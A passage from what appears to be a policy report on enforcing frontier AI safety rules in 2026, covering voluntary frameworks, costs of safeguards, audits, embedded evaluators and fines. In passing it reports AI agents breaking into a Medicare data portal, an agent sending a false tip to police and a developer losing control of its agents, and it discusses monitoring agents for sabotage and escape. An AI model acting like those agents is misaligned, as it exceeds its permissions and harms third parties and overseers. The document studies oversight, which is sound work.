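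Google DeepMind's third version was vaguer than its second in several places. The company had defined one danger level as AI that could accelerate AI research to, for example, twice its 2020–2024 rate, but it replaced that figure with the phrase "substantially accelerating". It also stopped naming the internal councils that review its decisions. Neither company explained its changes, so outsiders can't tell whether they were made because the companies had learned something or because they found the old promises inconvenient.

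Anthropic explained its reasons when it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally from version 3 of its policy in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) lists four further versions by 8 July, each with a marked-up copy of the changes. In November, the company unilaterally paused general releases anyway. To its credit, it did more than it had promised, but the decision was entirely its own. A pause on general release does not by itself stop a company from training its models or using them in-house.

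Voluntary restraint also depends on who works at the company. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who considered OpenAI's pause in training that summer a positive sign and a possible guide for other developers. The article also lists recent departures from OpenAI, including its head of safety systems and a former leader of its safety teams.

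Several frameworks let a company relax its safeguards if a rival does not have them. The version of Anthropic's policy that SaferAI scored let Anthropic lower its required safeguards in that case, because the company's own contribution to the risk "would be small". OpenAI had a similar clause. Google DeepMind's third version lets the company weigh the risk of a release against what competitors' models already add. Meta's strictest threshold applied only to a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack.

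In the release game, these clauses make sense for each company. If B has already released an unprotected model, criminals can use that one, so A's safeguard prevents less harm and still costs A $30 million. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the same pressure on companies to cross their own risk thresholds because competitors, including Chinese ones, may release similar models anyway. But the least careful company then sets the standard for all, as with exemptions for open models. A promise to match rivals could keep standards high if it also required a company to restore its safeguards when the rival did, and if the companies could check each other's security. They cannot easily do this, which is a reason to involve an outside auditor even in a voluntary scheme.

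### What safeguards cost

OpenAI has published the most definite figures. It paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, dated 18 August 2026, says the company's largest planned training run was still on hold and reports "great cost and delays" from the new security standards.

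On 7 August, OpenAI moved its Astra model into more secure environments because early tests suggested critical hacking ability. The use of chips for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. The restriction therefore mainly delayed one model and left few chips idle, and OpenAI still released Astra on 3 September. Moving chips to other models also limits how much such a restriction can slow a company overall.

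OpenAI estimates that monitoring its agents for signs of theft, sabotage or unauthorised access takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* cites a spokesperson who said the estimate reflects internal research. The figure is far higher than the roughly 1% for Anthropic's latest misuse classifiers, probably because following everything an agent does takes more work than screening a conversation for a few forbidden subjects. A company that monitored a quarter of its model use in this way would need about 5% more computing power across all its model use.

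There is much less evidence about lost customers. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a large part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission, but outsiders cannot measure the sales it gave up. Hugging Face's staff turned to a Chinese open model when commercial ones refused to examine attack code. Strict safeguards can therefore send legitimate customers elsewhere, but one case is not enough to tell how often this happens.

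There seems to be no sound public estimate of how compliance costs differ between large and small developers. Monitoring costs grow with use, so they are lower for small developers, but a security plan, a yearly audit and a team on call at night cost nearly the same at any size. If these fixed costs came to $10 million a year, they would be 2% of revenue for a company at California's $500 million threshold and 0.02% for one with $50 billion.

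Start-ups below the threshold avoid most of this, so the objection about small firms is weak against the three state laws. It is stronger for companies just above the line, and for any rule that required SL4 buildings from every frontier developer. The Institute for Progress suggested that the government share that burden by giving data centre builders faster permits and help with financing and security, in return for a commitment to protect against nation-state attackers. In the release game, this would make the safeguard cheaper instead of penalising the company that skips it.

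### Why developers ask for rules

On 21 August 2026, a month after it disclosed the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, whose reporting duty the attack had not triggered. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, describes OpenAI as the first major developer to request changes to the law. OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development.

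This was a reversal. A year earlier, OpenAI (2025) had written to Governor Newsom urging California to avoid requirements that duplicated or conflicted with federal and European ones, and it had lobbied against SB 53. Kim (2026) reports on the Korean news site iNews24 that the company's president, Greg Brockman, also gave a large sum to a political fund that opposes separate state rules. In September 2026 the company backed four more California bills. It said it had reconsidered some of them because of the "recent jump in capabilities" (The Star, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, 2026).

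That explanation is plausible. OpenAI had just lost control of its agents and had concluded that Astra was its first model with critical hacking ability. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote on 6 September that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. He wanted companies' voluntary frameworks to become widely mandated standards, enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies. OpenAI also wrote that AI-accelerated development "demands more than voluntary commitments". Such statements from a leading developer about its own industry weaken the case that voluntary measures are enough.

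A less flattering explanation for OpenAI's support of regulation is that rules would hurt its competitors. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites technology chief executive Darren Kimura, who pointed out that rivals may lack OpenAI's resources to absorb the costs. *OpenAI Endorses California Safety Bills* (Nair, 2026) calls the strategy a "regulatory moat", but also reports that OpenAI's proposed national rules would exempt start-ups and open-weight models. A company that mainly wanted to keep newcomers out would not ask for that exemption.

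OpenAI has already paid for many of the controls it wants California to require, and it might want to bind other large developers to them. Its position is like that of a company in the release game that has added the safeguard alone and earns 40. A rule that made its rival add the safeguard too would raise that to 80. OpenAI could therefore want the rule for purely commercial reasons, and the public could still benefit from it.

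Its request addresses its own recent failure better than it addresses other risks. It wants developers to watch for serious incidents in which a model could get past a third party's security and expose confidential information. That would cover another attack like the one on Hugging Face, but it would not close the law's gap on reporting stolen weights.

Anthropic's draft federal bill suggests another motive, which is to have a single set of rules. After the draft leaked in October and safety advocates objected, the company agreed to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others, but not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. A month later, Amodei proposed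 legislation with embedded evaluators and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. These measures would restrict Anthropic as much as its rivals, so they are better evidence of concern for the public than a bill that would also have freed the company from state rules.

Legislators can gauge a company's motives by checking which parts of its proposal would impose burdens it does not already bear. By that test, OpenAI's request for monitoring during training is weak evidence of its motives, though the requirement would improve the law. Support for letting someone else stop its releases would be stronger evidence, but OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint did not propose giving CAISI that power.

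## Whether a breach can be detected and punished

In the release game, a rule changed the companies' behaviour once the expected penalty for skipping a safeguard passed $30 million. The expected penalty is the size of the sanction multiplied by the chance that someone discovers the breach, proves it and makes the developer pay. If nine breaches in ten go unnoticed, a $300 million fine deters no better than a $30 million fine that is certain to be imposed.

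### Waiting for the developer to report

Two incidents in 2026 show how slow self-reporting can be. In June an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

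Neither incident involved stolen weights or misuse, and neither did much damage. A developer would have more reason to delay reporting the theft of its best model. Still, self-reporting can reveal things that no outsider would find. The Philadelphia police had marked the tip as spam, so they would probably never have learned that an AI model sent it if Anthropic had not told them.

A short legal deadline would not have solved the problem in Philadelphia. Under the European Code, the deadline runs from when the developer becomes aware of an incident, so a company that looks less carefully gets more time. A better rule would count from when a reasonably careful company would have noticed the incident.

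The developer also needs a reason to report the breaches it notices. Suppose that admitting a theft would cost a company $20 million in legal fees and lost customers, and that outsiders discover one in ten hidden thefts. If the fine for concealment were $1 million, hiding the theft would cost $2.1 million on average. The fine would have to exceed $180 million for reporting to be cheaper. A law can narrow this gap by being more lenient with companies that report promptly and by punishing concealment much more heavily than the original lapse.

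### Audits and whistleblowers

An auditor can find breaches that the company has not disclosed, but sees only a sample of its activity. Suppose a developer's plan requires two people to approve each transfer of its weights, and it makes 200 transfers a year. If managers skipped the second approval for 20 of them, an auditor who checked 30 at random would have about a 97% chance of finding at least one. If an engineer made a single unapproved transfer to steal the weights, the auditor would have only a 15% chance of finding it. Yearly audits are therefore likely to miss a single theft, though they are good at finding repeated violations, unless the auditor also searches the logs for unusual transfers.

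Employees can notice a single event on the day it happens. In November 2025, the European Commission opened a confidential channel for reporting breaches of the AI Act. California's protections for people who report cover only some staff and no contractors. Protection from dismissal may not be enough to persuade someone to report a breach. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10% to 30% of the money it collects in large cases. An award of 30% of California's maximum penalty would be $300,000, much less than the value of the shares a senior engineer at a frontier developer could forfeit by leaving. Informants also know only their own part of the company, and some are wrong, so somebody with access has to check what they report.

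### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside the company and can, in principle, carry out checks at any time. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models covertly work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Such tests also could not catch a theft of weights before release.

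On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Six METR staff have company equipment, workspace and internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's risk teams. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require redactions in preset categories, and it decides what falls within them. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026, in Ukrainian) lists customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture among the categories. METR may publicly call a redaction unjustified but may not reveal what Anthropic removed.

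On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced narrower agreements with four assessors. It can ask the assessors to make redactions or delay publication. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with the two OpenAI agreements whose terms are best known, which are described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

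| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people, no end date announced | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A few models, selected tests and past transcripts |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it in preset categories | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request it for intellectual property and other non-public information |
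| Other limits on publishing | No veto by Anthropic | What employees say needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof | Nothing about internal-only models |

All three groups are allowed to say how redactions affected their conclusions. METR, one of OpenAI's other two assessors, will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. The other, Goodfire, studies the inner workings of models and will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that the terms fall short of a pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to match Anthropic's employee-level access. Transluce also says its access is not comparable to that level.

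The rule on internal-only models is a serious restriction, because thieves can steal a model's weights long before its release. Transluce's unredacted findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can press the company to act, but Transluce does not mention sending them to a regulator.

METR's first large study inside Anthropic shows how much evidence a company can withhold from the public even when it cannot veto the conclusions. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks assessing how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions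 about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic could redact anything in this study that was not already public, which is broader than the preset categories announced in October. It said the redactions were meant to keep other AI developers from getting information that could speed up their work.

The study still gave outsiders information missing from Anthropic's own report. Anthropic had said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two, with a higher true figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In a separate paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models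 in use in July was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR (2026) had also found in May that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected the company to revise it. Evaluators who work by agreement with a developer can therefore publish unwelcome findings, even if readers cannot check the evidence.

OpenAI's four announced assessments mostly concern whether models behave as their developers intend. None covers the theft of weights or misuse by customers. An evaluator working near the security team might notice that the second approval had lapsed, but checking for this would not be part of the job.

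Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The point about authority is the most important, because METR's access depends on Anthropic's continued consent, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

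Another objection is that auditors may have little to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says that companies do not yet make standardised claims about risk that anyone can cleanly verify, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific safety claims for evaluators to confirm or refute. This should be easier for security than for loss of control, because a tester can try to disprove a claim such as that no employee acting alone can remove the weights.

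Adding evaluators also gives thieves more people to target. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March, and in May tried unsuccessfully to get internal data through a part of its system that it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information. A law that gives evaluators access to weights should hold them to the same security standard as the developer's own staff.

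### Proving what happened

An investigator who learns of a possible theft has to show who had access to the weights, what was taken and which rule the company broke. The developer holds almost all of the evidence. It may lose logs by accident, or its systems may delete them after 30 days, so if an engineer steals the weights in January and nobody suspects anything until June, the proof may be gone.

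A law could require developers to keep access records for at least two years, including a copy that the security team cannot alter. It could also let a court infer that missing records would have counted against the developer. The EU's fines for obstruction create a similar incentive. Regulators should be able to see material that developers may redact from published reports.

Proof also depends on the wording of the duty, because even complete logs cannot show that a company broke a vague promise.

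### What a fine has to cost

Skipping the controls against theft in the earlier example saves a developer $50 million, so the expected penalty has to be higher than that.

Penalties vary widely across several laws and bills. Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill that has not become law, would require developers to give the NSA access to a frontier model, including its weights, 21 days before release. Developers that failed to do so would be fined at least $100,000 a day. The table is for a developer with $50 billion in yearly turnover, and the chances of getting caught are invented.

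| Law or bill | Fine | Chance of paying it | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, one violation | $1 million | 50% | $500,000 |
| EU AI Act, 3% of turnover | $1.5 billion | 10% | $150 million |
| July FRONTIER Act, 60 days at the maximum | $600 million | 10% | $60 million |
| Warner bill, 60 days at the minimum | $6 million | 10% | $600,000 |

A single California fine would not deter this company even if the company were certain to pay it. At a 50% chance of detection, the state would have to prove 100 violations at the maximum rate for the expected fine to match the $50 million saving. New York, which charges up to $3 million for each later violation, would have to prove 34 at the same chance of detection. The European fine deters the company if its chance of paying is above about 3.3%.

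However, these are maximum fines, which regulators rarely impose for a first offence. If the company expected the AI Office to impose a tenth of the maximum, the expected cost would fall to $15 million, again less than the saving. A regulator may therefore deter more by publishing how it calculates fines, and sticking to that method, than by having a larger maximum that companies don't expect it to use.

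The Warner bill has a different weakness. Before bringing a case, the attorney general must give the developer seven days to correct the violation by withdrawing the model and giving the NSA access. A grace period like this makes sense for paperwork errors, but here a company could release a model without the review, earn money until somebody noticed, and then withdraw it, keeping the money and paying no fine.

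### Withdrawal, contracts and personal liability

Taking a model off the market can cost the developer more than any of these fines. If a fifth of its $50 billion in turnover came from the EU, a complete withdrawal would cost it about $27 million in sales a day, so two days of lost sales would exceed the $50 million saving. But a withdrawal would also cut off hospitals and businesses that had done nothing wrong. The regulator would probably hesitate to order one over a lapsed approval, and the developer would know that. The threat is more credible if the regulator can act in stages, for example by first stopping the developer from signing up new customers.

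Governments can also refuse to buy from a careless developer, and they don't need a new AI law to put security terms in a contract. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. A 10% chance of losing one of these contracts has an expected cost of at most $20 million, so the threat works best in addition to a fine. Governments also need to publish their criteria, or they could use security as a pretext to punish a supplier for something else.

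Under the False Claims Act, a contractor that knowingly misleads the government about its security in those contracts can also owe three times the government's loss, and an informant can receive a share. In May 2025 the defence contractors Raytheon and Nightwing agreed to pay $8.4 million to settle allegations of poor cybersecurity on government contracts. The former employee who brought the case received about $1.5 million, which is more than California's highest penalty for a single violation by an AI developer.

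Executives may pay more attention to a small risk to themselves than to a large one to their company. In 2022 a jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a felony after Uber paid hackers $100,000 and kept a breach secret. He received probation. The case probably discourages cover-ups, but it could also discourage good people from becoming security chiefs. The security chief is also often not the person who refused to fund better security.

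New York has a better approach. Its Department of Financial Services requires banks and insurers to state each year whether they comply with its cybersecurity rules, and both the chief executive and the security chief must sign the statement. The department also houses the new office that will supervise frontier developers. If that office required the same signatures, a developer's chief executive would have to ask, before signing, whether the second approval was still in use.

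### What regulators have done so far

The AI Office has had its enforcement powers over general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026, and it appears to have announced no fine or order under them. The law firm Wilson Sonsini explains on WSGR Data Advisor that the office prefers to start with a "technical compliance dialogue", in which officials question a provider about its compliance. The office expects these talks to intensify and is reserving its formal powers for cases they do not resolve, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103*. Joel Christoph of the Harvard Kennedy School, cited in the same newsletter, thinks the office's early choices, including how it treats companies that signed the Code, will shape how seriously developers take it.

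Dialogue makes sense in the first months, when neither side knows exactly what "adequate" protection means. But outsiders cannot tell whether private dialogue has led a developer to improve its security or only to write a better explanation. The office could publish what it asked for and whether the developer did it, leaving out details useful to thieves.

The Commission's formal cases under other digital laws have been slow. It opened proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act in December 2023 and imposed its first fine, of €120 million, two years later. At that pace, an AI Act case opened in August 2026 would end in the summer of 2028. The Commission began a second investigation of X in January 2026, over sexualised images made with its Grok tool, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*. The article also predicts that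 the new powers will add to tension with the large American developers, which could make the Commission more cautious.

California appears to have brought no case under SB 53. Bonta's lawsuit over Hugging Face relies on older laws. The best-known public allegation came in February 2026, when The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. Fortune reported that OpenAI had rated the model "High" for hacking ability, and the group said this rating triggered a requirement for extra safeguards in case the model acted against its developer's intentions. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods, and called the framework's wording ambiguous. The dispute is an early example of a vague framework protecting the company that wrote it,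 because an outside group found an apparent breach but could not establish that it was one.

Regulators need people who can judge such disputes for themselves. The Commission said in 2025 that the AI Office had more than 125 staff, but their work includes promoting European AI and funding research, and only one of the office's units is dedicated to AI safety. CAISI can test models but cannot fine anyone. Congress gave its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, up to $10 million for 2024. Rosen and Covino recommend at least $84 million a year for CAISI. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported in April 2026 that Chris Fall would be CAISI's new director. He gained experience of running large technical programmes as head of the Energy Department's Office of Science, but that doesn't show how many security testers he can recruit.

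Inspections may need few people. METR's study took about 27 person-weeks for one question at one company. Four such studies a year at each of five frontier developers would take about 550 person-weeks, or 12 people working full time. Even if security inspections took three times as long, 36 people could do them. Recruiting these people would be harder than funding their posts, because the developers they would inspect can pay far more. An agency could borrow specialists from national laboratories for a year or two, but would have to stop them from taking a job immediately afterwards at a company they had inspected.

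### What the power grid suggests

North American power companies have been subject to mandatory cybersecurity standards for more than 15 years. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes and enforces them. In the United States, a federal commission approves the standards and oversees the penalties, which can exceed $1.5 million per violation per day. The standards cover many of the controls that an AI developer needs, such as background checks, access records and prompt removal of access when somebody leaves.

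Auditors visit the operators most important to the grid at least every three years, but operators report most violations themselves. NERC encourages this by being more lenient with operators that self-report, and it resolves many minor violations without a fine once the operator has fixed them. An operator that doesn't report a violation risks having an auditor find it. Self-reporting therefore works much better in a system with regular inspections than it did in the Medicare and Philadelphia cases, where no inspection was due.

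Two cases show how the system handles larger failures. In 2018, NERC announced a $2.7 million penalty against a company later identified as Pacific Gas and Electric. A contractor had copied records of about 30,000 pieces of equipment onto its own network and left the records accessible from the internet for 70 days, until an outside researcher found them. In January 2019, NERC announced a $10 million penalty for 127 violations by a company that press reports identified as Duke Energy. NERC blamed the violations partly on managers' lack of involvement.

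Duke Energy's penalty came to about $79,000 per violation and roughly 0.04% of a year's revenue. If a penalty of that size changes a power company's behaviour, it is probably because the company also has to correct every failure under supervision and expects to be audited again. Power companies can often recover the cost of security from their customers through regulated prices. AI developers do not have regulated prices, so fines for them need to be larger to offset the money they would save by neglecting security.

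NERC long published penalties without naming the companies, to avoid helping attackers. In 2020 federal and NERC staff stopped publishing the individual cases altogether, so outsiders can no longer easily judge how well the standards work. AI regulators could avoid this problem by publishing the company's name and the size of the fine once the company has repaired the weakness, without describing the weakness in detail.

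No publicly known cyberattack has cut off power to customers in North America, but attacks did so in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016. This is weak evidence that the standards work, because Ukraine faced a much more determined enemy. The grid's record more strongly supports the claim that a regulator can inspect detailed security measures across an industry every year without stopping the industry from operating.

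### Developers and copies abroad

A regulator can fine a foreign developer, but collecting the money is difficult if the company has no local office or assets. Data protection authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands have fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, roughly €100 million in total since 2022. Clearview says European law does not apply to it and has reportedly not paid. The Dutch authority has considered holding Clearview's directors personally responsible, which might work better than fining the company if the directors want to travel to Europe.

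To give the regulator someone to deal with, the AI Act requires a provider outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU before placing a general-purpose model on the market there. Developers of open-source models are exempt unless the model has systemic risk. The representative must keep documents for the AI Office. If the provider breaks the law, the representative must resign and tell the office why. This requirement helps with a developer that wants European customers, but one that only posts its weights online may never appoint a representative.

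Restricting access to a market gives a regulator little power over a developer that gives its model away and earns nothing locally. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data after the company said that European law did not apply to it. DeepSeek's app disappeared from Italian app stores, but anyone in Italy could still download the model's weights.

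A domestic developer may also store its weights in another country. Its home regulator can still fine it, but usually cannot send an inspector into the foreign data centre without that country's permission. The law could require the developer's contract with the data centre to let the regulator's inspectors in, and forbid storage in countries whose laws would not allow such inspections. The developer would have to meet these conditions before sending the weights abroad, because the foreign government could seize the machines before the home regulator could object.

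If a thief has moved a stolen copy of a model to a country that won't cooperate, the regulator can ask cloud companies elsewhere to look for it on their machines. It can also work with other governments to seek sanctions against anyone who sells access to the model. A thief who runs the copy on private hardware without selling access will probably avoid both.
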